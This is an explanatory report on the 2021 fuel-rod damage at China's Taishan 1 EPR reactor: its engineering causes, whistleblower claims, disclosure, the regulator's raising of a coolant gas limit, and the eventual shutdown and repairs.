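Gas accidentally escaped from Taishan 1 on 5 April 2021, while staff were operating this treatment system. The NNSA rated the event level 0 and put the release at 0.00044 percent of the plant's annual limit. SpaceWar reported that official monitoring data for 2021 showed slightly more radiation near Taishan than at some other places. That is weak evidence of a leak, because natural radiation is high in parts of Guangdong.

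### Five rods in 63,865

The core has 63,865 fuel rods, in 241 assemblies of 265 rods each. Five damaged rods are 0.008 percent of the total, so the NNSA correctly described its estimate as less than 0.01 percent. According to World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*, the NNSA compared this with the 0.25 percent of rods that the plant's designers had assumed might fail. That would be about 160 rods.

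NucNet gives the same figure but describes it as the maximum the design allows, which could be misleading. The figure is an assumption engineers use to decide how much shielding and gas treatment a plant needs. There is a separate limit on radioactivity in the cooling water, so an operator can't ignore leaks until 160 rods have failed.

The industry's average leak rate is a stricter standard. By 2006 the worldwide average had fallen to about 14 leaks per million rods, according to IAEA figures quoted by World Nuclear News. At that rate, a core the size of Taishan 1's would have about one leaking rod. Five leaking rods were therefore more than usual for one reactor, but not alarming. In 2024, ASN recorded leaking fuel in six of France's 57 reactors and still considered the management of cladding satisfactory overall.

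### Why a small leak can get worse

A hole in a fuel rod lets gas out and water in. The water turns to steam and reacts with the zirconium in the cladding, which releases hydrogen. The zirconium absorbs some of the hydrogen and becomes brittle, so a second and larger crack may open far from the first hole. Water can then wash particles of uranium out of the pellets. Some of these particles settle on other rods, where their uranium continues to fission, so the water can stay contaminated even after the plant has replaced every leaking rod.

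When a spring breaks, the loose rod keeps rubbing, and pieces of the spring can damage neighbouring rods. On 22 July 2021, eight days before the shutdown, EDF said its analysis of Taishan 1's data showed the situation was still "evolving", according to Power Technology.

Cattenom 3, a French reactor whose fuel cladding failed in 2000, shows how continuing to run with damaged fuel can increase radioactive releases. La Gazette Nucléaire reports that noble gases in the reactor's cooling water rose to about 200 times their usual level. Most of the extra releases came when the reactor shut down. In the first two months of 2001, the four-reactor site released as much noble gas as in all of 2000, and about twice as much iodine and radioactive dust.

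Fuel damage affects workers mainly during maintenance. Caesium and fuel particles collect in pipes and pumps, which raises the dose to anyone working near them. Some particles emit alpha radiation and are especially harmful if inhaled, so staff may have to wear respirators for otherwise routine jobs.

Outsiders cannot calculate the extra dose at Taishan 1. CRIIRAD, a French group that runs its own radiation laboratory, asked ASN for data on water contamination and gas releases from September 2020 onwards in a letter, *Request for clarification concerning the cladding rupture incident* (2021). ASN's reply did not contain the data CRIIRAD wanted, so in February 2022 it asked EDF for the same data.

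### The broken springs

Taishan 1 began its second cycle at the end of September 2020, and readings from the cooling water gradually became abnormal. After the shutdown, CGN unloaded the fuel and examined it. EDF's January 2022 *Update on the Flamanville EPR* attributes the problem to "mechanical wear". EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021* adds that the wear was near the bottom of the rods and followed the failure of small parts that held them in place.

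The fullest public explanation comes from *Retour d'expérience des projets d'EPR dans le monde* (2022), a report by IRSN, the institute that did ASN's technical reviews until the two merged. The report attributes the broken springs to stress corrosion, in which metal under tension slowly cracks in water that would otherwise do it little harm. The tension was left over from manufacturing. In most parts of a reactor, neutrons relieve this tension before the metal can crack.

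The springs that broke at Taishan received too few neutrons to relieve their tension. They were in assemblies at the edge of the core, where neutrons are scarce, and in the bottom grids, which in an EPR sit below the lowest fuel pellets. CGN had also raised the reactor's power rather slowly during its first start-up, so the springs stayed under tension for longer. All the leaking rods were in assemblies that had spent the first cycle at the edge.

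In June 2021, before anyone had examined the fuel, the NNSA said that "uncontrollable factors" in manufacturing, transport and loading made a few leaks unavoidable. It was partly right about manufacturing, but the factor could be controlled. Springs had already broken this way in French reactors, and EDF had for some years been using grids there that were heat-treated to relax the metal. Taishan 1's first fuel evidently lacked this improvement.

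### The flow at the bottom of the vessel

CGN's inspection revealed a second problem. After a few months of operation, Taishan 1's instruments had shown power shifting back and forth between quarters of the core, roughly once a second. IRSN attributes this to uneven coolant flow pushing the fuel assemblies from side to side.

In an EPR, water flows down the inside wall of the reactor vessel, turns at the bottom and rises through the core. Older French vessels have plates and columns below the core, partly to support measuring instruments, and these also steady the flow. An EPR's instruments enter from the top. The space below its core is smaller and contains only a device that distributes the water but does not cover the whole area where water enters. The designers had tested the arrangement on a one-fifth scale model, but the tests did not predict the movement at Taishan.

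Assemblies at the edge rubbed against the heavy reflector, a rigid structure around the core, and this wore away parts of their grids. The rubbing grew worse in the second cycle. According to ASN (2023), EDF believes that radiation had made the assemblies less stiff, so they swung further.

In 2022 IRSN described the broken springs and the moving assemblies separately, but its January 2023 opinion connected them. According to extracts in La Gazette Nucléaire, IRSN agreed with EDF that the force of the water in the lower part of the assemblies made leaks more likely. It also attributed the uneven flow to a "design anomaly" in the lower part of EPR vessels.

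This is hard to reconcile with EDF's statement a year earlier that the wear "does not question the design of the EPR". EDF could defend that statement for the broken springs, since older reactors had also had them. But the vessel and its flow problem were both new.

### What the whistleblower got right

CRIIRAD's letter to ASN, dated 27 November 2021, contained the first detailed public account of the damage. It drew on information from an unnamed whistleblower in the nuclear industry, and CRIIRAD phrased many of the claims as questions, asking ASN to confirm them. A second letter, CRIIRAD's *Les incidents survenus sur l’EPR Taishan 1* (2022), put a longer list of questions to EDF.

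| Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Many springs had broken | EDF and IRSN confirmed it |
| Flow at the bottom of the vessel made assemblies move, especially at the edge | IRSN confirmed it |
| Some grids had lost their plates on the side facing the reflector | IRSN confirmed heavy wear on a limited number of assemblies, but not that plates were missing |
| Abnormal vibration was the main cause of the damage | Partly confirmed: vibration wore through the cladding, but stress corrosion had broken the springs first |
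| About 70 rods in about 30 assemblies were leaking | No official count, though IRSN refers to "numerous" leaks |
| Taishan 2 had to run at half power to limit vibration | Not confirmed, and unlikely for most of 2022 |

The last claim, which CRIIRAD itself called unconfirmed, can be checked against IAEA data in La Gazette Nucléaire. Taishan 2 ran for 64.5 percent of 2022 and generated 57.1 percent of its maximum possible output for the year, so it averaged about 89 percent of full power while running. It could have spent some weeks at half power, but not most of the year.

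The number of leaking rods matters more. The NNSA's figure of about five was an estimate based on the cooling water, made about six weeks before the shutdown. IRSN later reported leaks in a "significant number" of assemblies, which five rods could hardly account for. Either the estimate was too low from the start or many more rods failed in those six weeks. When the reactor restarted in 2022, World Nuclear News' *Chinese EPR resumes power supply after extended outage* still gave the NNSA's estimate of about five.

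The whistleblower's figure of seventy leaking rods is plausible. It works out to slightly more than two per affected assembly, compared with nearly two at Nogent 2, and the whistleblower was right about the springs and the flow. Seventy rods would be 0.11 percent of the rods in the core. That is less than half the design assumption of 0.25 percent, but fourteen times the NNSA's estimate and nearly eighty times the industry average.

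CRIIRAD argued that if the flaw in the vessel was real, EPRs in France and Finland probably could not start safely without complex and costly repairs. According to La Gazette Nucléaire, ASN replied that the device for distributing water was removable and could be replaced if necessary. Both reactors have since started with their original vessels, the French one after changes to its fuel.

### The repair and a second long outage

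S&P Global's *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods* (2021) reports an early prediction by a French anti-nuclear campaigner that replacing the damaged fuel would close the reactor for six months if all went well and a year if it didn't. The reactor was closed for 381 days. At full power, it would have earned about 6.6 billion yuan in that time, based on the price EDF gives for Taishan's electricity, 435 yuan per megawatt-hour. Planned refuelling would have reduced that amount anyway.

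The NNSA inspected the reactor from 26 to 29 July 2022 and then approved its restart, according to Nuclear Engineering International. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* dates its reconnection to the grid to 15 August. CGN had replaced damaged fuel, but Taishan 1 presumably still had its original device for distributing water, since EDF was only considering a redesigned one for EPRs that October.

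The reactor averaged about three-quarters of full power between the restart and the end of 2022, based on the IAEA data. The operator may have limited power out of caution about vibration, but operators also raise power gradually after such a long shutdown.

Taishan 1 stopped again around the beginning of February 2023 and was still shut that August. The French weekly Le Canard enchaîné, cited by La Gazette Nucléaire, attributed the shutdown to unexpectedly fast corrosion of the cladding. Inspectors had already seen this corrosion near the top of some assemblies after the 2021 shutdown. The oxide on the cladding's surface was flaking off, which can weaken a rod and make it more likely to fail in an accident.

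EDF attributes the corrosion to too little iron in some batches of M5, Framatome's zirconium alloy, and to small steam bubbles on the hottest parts of the rods. EDF had found the same problem in several French reactors, so the EPR's vessel did not cause it. The link with the 2023 outage is less certain. La Gazette Nucléaire says only that the corrosion may have caused the shutdown, and part of the outage may have been for inspection or refuelling.

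Taishan 1 was certainly running again in 2024, because the plant's two reactors generated 22.8 terawatt-hours that year and one alone could have produced at most 14.6. When the plant reported loose chips in one of Taishan 1's steam generators in spring 2026, all three safety barriers were intact, which suggests the reactor did not have another serious fuel leak at the time.

### Changes at other EPRs

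The fuel for Flamanville 3, the French EPR, was on site but had not been used, so EDF could change it without handling radioactive assemblies. EDF replaced the 64 assemblies meant for the edge of the core, about a quarter of the total. The new ones have heat-treated grids to prevent stress corrosion and use a stiffer alloy, Q12, to limit sideways movement. IRSN approved the plan without reservations in January 2023, according to EDF.

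EDF also adjusted the reactor's protection system to filter out signals of rapid power swings that would otherwise cause needless emergency shutdowns. The fuel assemblies can still move, though, and their movement can affect how an accident develops. EDF therefore recalculated how some accidents would unfold and tightened other limits, so operators must run the reactor within a narrower range of conditions.

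ASN wanted further checks before Flamanville 3 could start. At its request, IRSN (2023) reviewed how EDF had dealt with the power swings. A separate IRSN opinion that November covered the corrosion of M5 (IRSN, 2023). ASN then concluded that the reactor could start safely.

The longer-term remedy is a new device for the bottom of the vessel. EDF planned to test it on a scale model and install it after Flamanville 3's first few cycles. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, argued in August 2023 that EDF should install it before the reactor started, because radiation would make the work very difficult afterwards. EDF's approach avoided another delay to a project already more than a decade late, but the new fuel has to withstand the uneven flow until the device is installed.

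Flamanville 3 first supplied electricity in December 2024. Four months later EDF said it would rebuild the whole core with reinforced fuel after the first cycle, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EDF to restructure Flamanville 3 EPR core*. EDF called this a precaution and said no rods were leaking. The absence of reported leaks was encouraging but not conclusive, because Taishan 1's leaks became apparent only in its second cycle.

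EDF also changed the design of Hinkley Point C, the two EPRs it is building in England, in response to Taishan. In Finland, Olkiluoto 3 has been in regular operation since 2023.

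## How did the fuel damage become public?

The public learned of the problem at Taishan 1 on 14 June 2021, after someone leaked a memo that Framatome had sent to the US Department of Energy. The plant's French part-owner says it had discussed possible fuel leaks since October 2020. The NNSA appears to have said nothing publicly about the fuel until 16 June. China's reporting rules apparently did not require an announcement, and nobody outside the plant is known to have been in danger. But when journalists asked CGN about the reactor, its first statement did not mention the fuel.

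### What the owners knew

A joint venture, TNPJVC, owns and runs the plant. CGN holds 51 percent, EDF 30 percent and the provincial power company Guangdong Energy Group 19 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese EPR experiences 'performance issue'*. Some accounts put CGN's stake at 70 percent because they include the provincial company's share.

EDF could get information in two ways. As a shareholder, it could question the plant's management through the board. Its subsidiary Framatome was also a contractor and fuel supplier to the plant, so Framatome needed readings from the cooling water to work out what was wrong.

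The October 2020 date comes from an EDF spokesperson, who said the owners first discussed a possible leak after a refuelling outage that month, when measurements suggested a "lack of tightness" in the rods (Gan and Cohen, 2021, *China says radiation levels are normal around Taishan nuclear power plant*). The date fits the reactor's history, since its second cycle began at the end of September. The Chinese statements of June 2021 were vaguer. The CAEA, the industry authority, told the IAEA only that the failure was recent.

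By late spring Framatome had detailed figures, including how close the reactor was to its gas limit on 30 May. But EDF, a shareholder in the plant, apparently did not have all the data it wanted. On 14 June it asked for an extraordinary board meeting where the managers would "present all the data and the necessary decisions". It also said it did not know why the rods had deteriorated. EDF may have wanted the meeting partly to put pressure on CGN, but it would have needed the meeting less if it had had full access to the data.

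The French regulator, ASN, was also looking for information. It had proposed a technical dialogue with the NNSA about Taishan 1, according to *Taishan-1 / Safety Guaranteed Following Minor Fuel Rod Cladding Failure, Says China* (Dalton, 2021). This suggests the two regulators had not yet discussed the problem in any depth, although France was building a reactor of the same design.

### The gas release in April

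The NNSA did publicly report one event at Taishan 1 that spring, the small accidental gas release of 5 April. Staff were filling a water seal, a section of pipe in which water blocks gas, while the reactor was at full power. The first filling did not work properly, and radioactive gas entered the pipe. The second filling pushed the gas into the ventilation system and up the chimney, where it set off an alarm.

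According to the NNSA's notice, reprinted in Huanqiu's *国家核安全局:台山核电厂发生一起0级运行事件* (2021), the work began at 11:45 and the reading fell below the alarm threshold at 13:58. The operator reported the event on its website, and the Hong Kong government's *Operational event at Taishan Nuclear Power Station* (2021) announced it on 8 April. An Associated Press report in the Daily Herald (2021) dates the release to 9 April, perhaps through confusion with the date of the NNSA's notice.

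Neither notice mentions damaged fuel. By April the owners had suspected leaking rods for about six months, and those rods would have been adding gas to the same treatment system. This gas may have made the release slightly larger, but the faulty water seal caused it.

China's reporting rules help explain why the NNSA announced the radioactive release but not the extra gas in the cooling water. Its notice cites a clause under which even a tiny accidental release is an operational event. The extra gas apparently did not count as one while it stayed within the plant's limit.

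The Hong Kong government's *Situation at Taishan Nuclear Power Station* (2021) supports this reading. Guangdong's agreement to notify Hong Kong covers even level 0 events, yet Hong Kong had received only two notices about Taishan that year, for the February shutdown and the April release. The government said the fuel problem did not trigger the agreement. The fault therefore did not have to be made public even though it had lasted for months, while the two-hour April release became public within days. If the limit determined what the plant had to report, the NNSA's decision to raise it affected disclosure as well as shutdown.

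### Why Framatome wrote to Washington

Framatome first told the US Department of Energy about a potential problem in late May, according to CNN's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021). On 3 June it formally asked for permission to provide "operational safety assistance". In a memo on 8 June, it asked for a faster decision and described "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public". It also claimed that the NNSA had more than doubled a limit and that the plant might seek another increase to keep running. At the time, more than 20 cities in Guangdong were rationing electricity, according to Bloomberg's *China Says Nuclear Plant Operating Safely After Radiation Report* (2021).

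Nuclear Engineering International asked why Framatome would turn to the United States, which had no experience of running an EPR. Most of the answer is in the memo, which shows that Framatome wanted permission to "transfer technical data and assistance" rather than advice. Jeremy Gordon, a nuclear communications consultant, explains that some of the information Framatome needed to share with CGN came from the United States.

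Framatome has an American subsidiary that designs and makes reactor fuel. The US export rules known as Part 810, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, apply to companies under American jurisdiction. They cover technology for fuel, cladding and the equipment that holds a reactor's cooling water, and they treat computer codes as technical data. Framatome could therefore have needed permission to export American software for estimating how many rods were leaking, though it has not said what it wanted to send.

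Exports to China normally need specific authorisation from the US energy secretary. The State Department must agree, and the secretary must consult the Commerce and Defense Departments and the American nuclear regulator.

Nuclear technology was especially hard to transfer to CGN. In 2018, citing fears that China would divert nuclear technology to military use, the US government adopted a presumption of denial for any transfer to CGN or its subsidiaries, according to World Nuclear News' *USA announces China export policy*. The same policy favoured approval for technology that would make Chinese reactors safer to operate. The law firm Hogan Lovells concluded in *US Government Clamps Down on Nuclear Exports to China* that the presumption of denial appeared to take priority when the two conflicted. In August 2019 the US government also put CGN on its Entity List, which restricts access to American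 technology.

### How much the export rules explain

Part 810 has two faster routes, set out in eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities*. One is for a "current or imminent radiological emergency" that seriously endangers people outside the plant and that the Energy Department thinks cannot be handled any other way. A company must notify the department and can then go ahead unless the department objects within 48 hours. The other is for operational safety assistance to existing reactors and requires the department's written approval within 45 days. CNN was probably referring to these routes when it reported that there were only two grounds for a waiver, one of them an imminent radiological threat.

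Framatome's first request used the language of the 45-day route, so the company might have had to wait until 18 July. Five days after that request, it asked for a faster decision in language much closer to the 48-hour route, including "imminent", "radiological" and "off-site population". Whoever wrote the memo therefore probably had the emergency rule in mind. The presumption against CGN was another reason to make the case as strongly as possible.

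The memo does not exactly match the rule, however, which refers to an "emergency" rather than a "threat". If Framatome had formally used the emergency route on 8 June, the department would have had until about 10 June to object. But on 14 June CNN still described US permission as a possibility. Framatome was therefore probably trying to speed up its existing request, though the department has not published the full correspondence.

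The warning still has some value as evidence despite the export rules. Framatome was making a factual claim to a US government department, and knowingly lying to the US government can be a crime. It supported the claim with figures, and the department could have asked to see the data behind them.

But on 11 June, three days after the memo, Framatome told CNN that it was helping to resolve a "performance issue" and that the plant was "operating within the safety parameters". Both accounts could be true if Framatome thought the parameters had become too loose. Even so, a company expecting imminent harm to the public would be unlikely to call the problem a performance issue. Framatome had reason to sound alarmed to the Energy Department, which could speed up its request, but calm in public, because it had a reactor design to sell.

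The most likely explanation is that Framatome was worried that the damage was getting worse, but chose its words to get a quick decision. American officials did not think the plant was at "crisis level", although a source told CNN that the leak was increasing. The reactor ran for another seven weeks with no known harm to anyone outside it. Framatome's phrase is therefore good evidence that the company was worried about the fuel, but not that the public was in danger.

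### From the memo to the news

The State Department obtained the memo and contacted the French government. The U.S. National Security Council held at least three meetings about Taishan in the week before CNN's report. American officials also contacted China. They told CNN that treaties on nuclear accidents would have required the United States to disclose it if the Chinese public was at risk, so they presumably saw no such risk.

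CNN did not say who gave it the memo, but it relied heavily on American officials, so the leak may have come from Washington. Framatome would not discuss the memo's contents. Framatome had willingly told the US government about the reactor, but the public learned of the request only through the leak. Framatome issued its first statement a few hours after CNN sent questions, and EDF issued its first after the story appeared.

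Parts of CNN's report were confusing. It described the Chinese NNSA as responsible for the military uses of nuclear science, which is the job of the American agency with the same initials. The American agency also happens to handle Part 810 requests. Many readers would have taken "leak" to mean radioactive material was escaping from the plant, when the main problem was gas escaping from the rods into the closed primary circuit.

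The first public statements differed a good deal in how much they revealed.

| Date | Source | Main message | Mentioned damaged fuel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Framatome | "Performance issue"; plant within safety parameters | No |
| 13 June | CGN | Both reactors operating; environmental readings normal | No |
| 14 June | EDF | Gas building up in the primary circuit; later, deteriorating fuel rods | Yes |
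| 15 June | Chinese foreign ministry | Plant meets all technical requirements; no abnormal radiation | No |
| 15 June | Hong Kong government | NNSA says plant is safe, with no leak to the environment | No |
| 16 June | MEE and NNSA | About five damaged rods; no leak to the environment | Yes |
| 16 June | CAEA, through the IAEA | Minor cladding failure; no radiation release | Yes |

EDF explained the problem two days before the Chinese authorities did. At a press conference on 14 June, its spokesman said the plant had collected and treated xenon and krypton from the damaged rods, then released the gas within authorised limits, according to AFP's *China nuclear plant releases gas to fix issue* (2021). He called the releases "controlled emissions", not contamination.

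This is hard to reconcile with the CAEA's statement to the IAEA (2021) that monitoring had confirmed there was "no radiation release". The CAEA presumably meant no accidental or harmful release, because reactors routinely discharge small amounts of treated gas. But taken literally, its statement contradicted EDF's, and some gas had already escaped by accident in the April event.

The IAEA also cited the CAEA as its source, not the safety regulator (the NNSA). IAEA reviewers had warned in 2010 that the regulator might be left out of reports on events at Chinese plants. The NNSA did say on 16 June that it would stay in contact with the IAEA and the French regulator.

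S&P Global called the environment ministry's statement of 16 June the first official explanation. In it, the NNSA estimated the number of damaged rods and acknowledged that it had approved limits on gas in the cooling water. The regulator denied CNN's report that it had raised limits on radiation outside the plant.

### What Hong Kong learned

Taishan is about 140 kilometres west of Hong Kong, where the news caused concern. The territory's leader, Carrie Lam, promised to ask Guangdong for information and pass on any developments, according to the Macau Daily Times. Her officials contacted mainland ministries on 14 and 15 June. The NNSA assured Lam's officials that the plant was safe and had not leaked radiation into the environment, according to the Hong Kong government's *Power plant deemed safe* (2021).

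Hong Kong's statements on 15 June did not mention the fuel. On 16 June a reporter asked the security secretary, John Lee, whether the government would publish figures from Taishan. In the Hong Kong government's *S for S speaks on Taishan Nuclear Power Station* (2021), Lee replied that there was a system for releasing information and that Hong Kong knew of only two level 0 events. Either the NNSA had not told Hong Kong about the damaged rods by 15 June, or Hong Kong officials knew and did not say so.

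Hong Kong had its own evidence that the public was safe. The city's observatory runs 12 radiation monitoring stations, and their readings had been normal for the previous year. The readings are useful because they did not depend on CGN or the NNSA, but stations so far from the plant could easily miss a small release.

### Concealment or routine silence?

The case against an announcement is that fuel leaks are fairly common, plants have procedures for handling them, and announcing every leaking rod could alarm people about something that posed no danger to them. David Fickling, a Bloomberg columnist, cites an IAEA study that found more than 2 percent of American fuel assemblies leaked between 1994 and 2006. Gordon also regards such damage as normal.

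But the gas at Taishan may have been more unusual than the NNSA's phrase "a common phenomenon" suggested. According to Sfen, a deputy head of IRSN called such gas in the primary circuit "quite rare". She agreed that it could happen during a plant's lifetime and that the reactor was not in an accident condition.

Regulators can also disclose a problem without announcing an emergency. In its review of 2024, ASN reported how many French reactors had leaking fuel, without treating each case as an accident. The NNSA could have published a similar note about Taishan 1. The problem was of particular interest abroad because companies were building four more EPRs in Europe.

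CGN's statement of 13 June is harder to defend, because it followed questions from journalists. CGN said that the reactors met all requirements, that environmental readings were normal, and that Taishan 2 had returned to the grid after an overhaul. Roxburgh reported for AFP that the statement did not refer to any leak or incident. Each claim may have been accurate, but readers could not have learned from the statement about the fuel problem that had prompted the questions.

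Gordon criticises the delay as well as the wording. He notes that most nuclear operators practise making a first public statement within an hour, while the NNSA took 44 hours after CNN's report to give a substantial explanation. The Dragon Boat Festival holiday may account for some of the delay. But CGN published a statement on the Sunday of that holiday, so staffing does not explain why its statement did not mention the fuel.

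EDF deserves some of the criticism too. By its own account, it had known of a possible leak for about eight months, yet it apparently told the public nothing until CNN's report in June. Announcing problems is normally the operator's job, and EDF, as a minority shareholder, may have had to keep plant data confidential. But because the French state's utility kept quiet along with its Chinese partner, their silence is weak evidence of a specifically Chinese habit of secrecy. The two companies differed more after CNN's report. EDF identified the damaged fuel the same day.

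The evidence supports the complaint that CGN avoided the subject when asked and that the NNSA explained the damage only after a foreign news report, but not the broader charge that China hid a dangerous accident. Without the leaked memo, the first public sign of trouble might have been the reactor's shutdown at the end of July, if CGN had still decided to stop it then.

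## Did the regulator relax a limit to keep Taishan 1 running?

The NNSA raised the limit on radioactive gas in Taishan 1's cooling water. On Framatome's figures, CGN would otherwise have had to shut the reactor down by the end of May 2021. There is no good evidence that the NNSA raised any limit on radiation outside the plant, and news reports that it did are probably wrong. The NNSA may have had sound technical reasons for raising the cooling-water limit, but it has not explained them publicly.

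### What Framatome alleged and what the NNSA denied

CNN reported that Framatome had accused the Chinese safety authority of raising the acceptable limits for radiation detected outside the plant to avoid shutting it down. Such limits protect people living nearby, so the accusation was serious.

The passages CNN quoted from the 8 June memo describe a narrower change. Framatome wrote that TNPJVC, the joint venture running the plant, had to stay below a "regulatory limit" or shut the reactor down, and that the limit was meant to keep doses outside the plant acceptable. The NNSA had first set it at the French level, then more than doubled it "due to the increasing number of failures". By 30 May the reactor had reached 90 percent of the new limit, and Framatome feared the operator was asking for another increase. This was almost certainly a limit on gas in the cooling water, because leaking fuel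 rods pushed the reactor towards it and exceeding it would force a shutdown. But Framatome also used the phrase "off-site dose limits", which probably explains CNN's version.

On 16 June the NNSA called CNN's report untrue. It said it had reviewed and approved limits on noble gases in the primary circuit, and that these had "nothing to do with" radiation detection outside the plant. According to NucNet, this was a revision of the plant's technical specifications for chemistry and radiochemistry. S&P Global understood the statement as acknowledging an increase, while World Nuclear News reported only that the NNSA had approved "the relevant limits". The NNSA rebutted CNN's version of the accusation but left Framatome's largely unanswered. None of these accounts reports the NNSA denying that it raised the coolant limit, or giving the size or date of the change.

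The South China Morning Post's *'No abnormal radiation'* quotes a blunter denial from Wang Yingsu of the China Electric Power Promotion Council: "China would not revise the radiation limit ..." Wang spoke for an industry body and gave no details, so the denial adds little to the NNSA's statement.

### Two kinds of limit

Off-site limits cap what a plant may release in a year and the dose its neighbours may receive. By the NNSA's figures, reprinted in Huanqiu, Taishan would have reached its annual limit only after about 230,000 releases like the accidental one in April 2021. The plant's routine discharges of treated gas also count towards the limit, but nothing suggests they came close to it. Raising the off-site limit would therefore have done little to keep the reactor running.

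The coolant limit is an operating limit in the technical specifications the plant must follow under its licence. Sfen, the French nuclear society, explains how such a limit works. Staff regularly measure the radioactivity of the coolant. If it rises but stays below the limit, they measure more often, look for the cause and remove the leaking fuel at the next planned outage. If it passes the limit, they shut the reactor down and unload the leaking fuel.

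Engineers usually check a coolant limit by assuming the water is already at that limit when an accident, such as a burst steam generator tube, lets some of it escape. They then calculate the dose to someone at the edge of the site and compare it with the dose the regulator allows for such an accident. Doubling the noble gas limit doubles the calculated dose from those gases in the cooling water. The NNSA was therefore right that the coolant limit is separate from radiation monitoring outside the plant, but Framatome was also right that a higher limit can increase the risk to people there.

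A regulator may also set the limit well below the level at which an accident would become dangerous, to make operators deal with damaged fuel early. Raising such a limit might still leave people nearby adequately protected but let the fuel deteriorate further. It is not known how much margin of this kind the original limit at Taishan included.

New fuel, better measurements or more accurate accident calculations can justify revising a limit. In a sound application to the NNSA, the operator would repeat the accident calculations at the higher value, estimate the extra dose to maintenance workers and explain how it would notice if the damage sped up. The NNSA could then approve the change with conditions, such as an expiry date or daily sampling.

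Chinese rules gave little guidance on such decisions at the time. In the drafting note for its 2022 guide on plant modifications, the NNSA acknowledged that the existing rules were vague about temporary changes. A higher limit meant to keep a reactor running until its next refuelling would be one such change. The rules also did not rank changes important to safety by how much they affected safety, which made it harder to focus reviewers on the riskiest ones.

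### The missing numbers

Neither the NNSA nor CGN has given the old and new limits, and no reliable source reports both. The figures in circulation are in gigabecquerels per tonne of cooling water. One gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays per second.

Most of the figures can be traced only to second-hand accounts. In the Physics Forums thread *Taishan nuclear reactor Xenon problem*, a user called etudiant relayed a report from the French newspaper Le Figaro that the noble gas level at Taishan 1 had passed 300 gigabecquerels per tonne by the end of May. Another participant, quoting technical documents, wrote that after 28 assemblies leaked at Cattenom 3 in 2001, the French authorities set noble gas limits of 50 or 100 gigabecquerels per tonne for reactors of that type, depending on how long the leaking fuel had been in use. The same participant cited more recent information from EDF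 that put the current French limit at 150. If that is right, France has also relaxed a limit of this kind.

These numbers fit Framatome's memo fairly well. If 300 gigabecquerels per tonne was 90 percent of the new Chinese limit, the limit was about 333, or 2.2 times the French figure of 150, which agrees with "more than double". But this is weak confirmation, because Le Figaro may have got its number from the same French companies. The online discussion also contains a figure of more than 1,000 gigabecquerels per tonne. That would imply a Chinese limit over seven times the French one, which Framatome is unlikely to have described as "more than double".

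If the new limit was at least twice the old one, 90 percent of it was at least 1.8 times the old one. So whatever the exact figures, the reactor had passed its original limit by 30 May, and without the NNSA's approval CGN would have had to shut it down. This conclusion relies on Framatome's memo, which the company wrote to get a quick export decision from Washington, but the NNSA has not publicly disputed the memo's percentages.

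### What EDF would have done in France

EDF did not call for a shutdown at first. On 14 June, when it asked for an extraordinary board meeting, its spokesman said it was "premature" to talk about stopping the reactor. By the time the board met on 22 July, EDF had analysed the operator's data and changed its position.

In a statement about the meeting, EDF (2021) said that under its procedures for French reactors, it would shut this one down to "accurately assess the situation in progress and stop its development". It also said that the cooling water was still within the limits in force at Taishan, and that those limits were "consistent with international practices". Hong Kong Free Press' *France would have shut down reactor if it saw a fault similar* (2021) reports that an EDF executive told journalists the situation was "not urgent". Salisbury CND's *Chinese Reactor with Problems* (2021),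 which summarizes CNN's reporting, quotes a spokesperson who called it a "serious situation that is evolving", though not an emergency.

France has a legal threshold for coolant activity, but EDF can stop a reactor sooner under its own operating procedures. Sfen says that no French reactor had shut down mid-cycle for passing the threshold since the 1990s. EDF shut down Nogent 2 in 2002 because of leaking fuel, presumably before coolant activity reached the threshold.

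In the July statement, EDF referred only to its procedures and the still-developing damage, and did not say that Taishan 1 had passed the French legal limit. Yet Framatome, EDF's subsidiary, had told the US government that the original Taishan limit matched the French one, and its figures put the reactor well above that level. If Framatome was right, French law would have required a shutdown weeks earlier, whatever EDF's procedures were. EDF had good reason to be tactful, since it needed CGN's cooperation to find out what had damaged the fuel.

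CRIIRAD, a French radiation laboratory, thought the plant should have stopped well before July to limit the risk to workers and residents. In November 2021 it asked the French regulator, ASN, whether ASN would have demanded a much earlier shutdown in France and, if so, on what date. An answer with a date would have shown how far apart the two countries' rules were.

EDF could not shut the reactor down itself because the decision belonged to TNPJVC, where CGN and its provincial partner could outvote EDF, which held 30 percent. EDF analysed the data, argued its case to the board and published its disagreement. The NNSA could have ordered a shutdown but is not known to have done so.

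### The shutdown of 30 July

CGN announced the shutdown eight days after the board meeting. It said it would find the cause of the damage and replace the affected fuel, and called the decision "safety first and conservative decision-making", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Unit 1 of China's Taishan NPP taken off line for repair*. CGN said the decision followed "full communication" between Chinese and French technical staff. But it maintained that the damage was within the permitted range and the reactor could keep running stably, according to World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*.

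CRIIRAD estimates that the shutdown came about six months before the planned end of the fuel cycle. IRSN, the institute that advised ASN, attributes the shutdown to a large rise in the radioactivity of the cooling water. That explanation is hard to reconcile with CGN's claim that it stopped a stable reactor purely out of caution.

The readings from the two months before the shutdown are also puzzling. The reactor was at 90 percent of its new limit on 30 May, and according to etudiant, the readings had worsened steadily since the previous October. At that pace, they would have reached the limit around the end of June, but EDF said on 22 July that they were still below it. The increase may have slowed, since xenon-133 decays within days and its level rises only if rods leak faster. CGN may also have removed more gas from the water or run the reactor at lower power. Or the NNSA may have raised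 the limit again, as Framatome had feared, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Power shortage, national practice or outside pressure?

The least charitable explanation is that the NNSA gave way to CGN because Guangdong was short of electricity. Taishan 1 was one of the largest generating units in the world, and CGN also stood to lose revenue from an early shutdown.

The dates do not fit very well with the power shortage as an explanation. According to etudiant, again relaying Le Figaro, the operator asked for a higher limit in December 2020, about six months before Bloomberg reported power rationing in the province. The NNSA approved the request later, on a date that is not public, so the shortage could still have influenced its decision. CGN stopped the reactor at the end of July, when air conditioning keeps Guangdong's electricity demand close to its peak. If maintaining the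 electricity supply had been the overriding concern, CGN would have tried to wait until autumn. In its statement, as Nuclear Engineering International translates it, CGN also linked the shutdown to construction work on the power grid. The company therefore seems to have considered the electricity supply when it chose the date, which is normal for any large power station.

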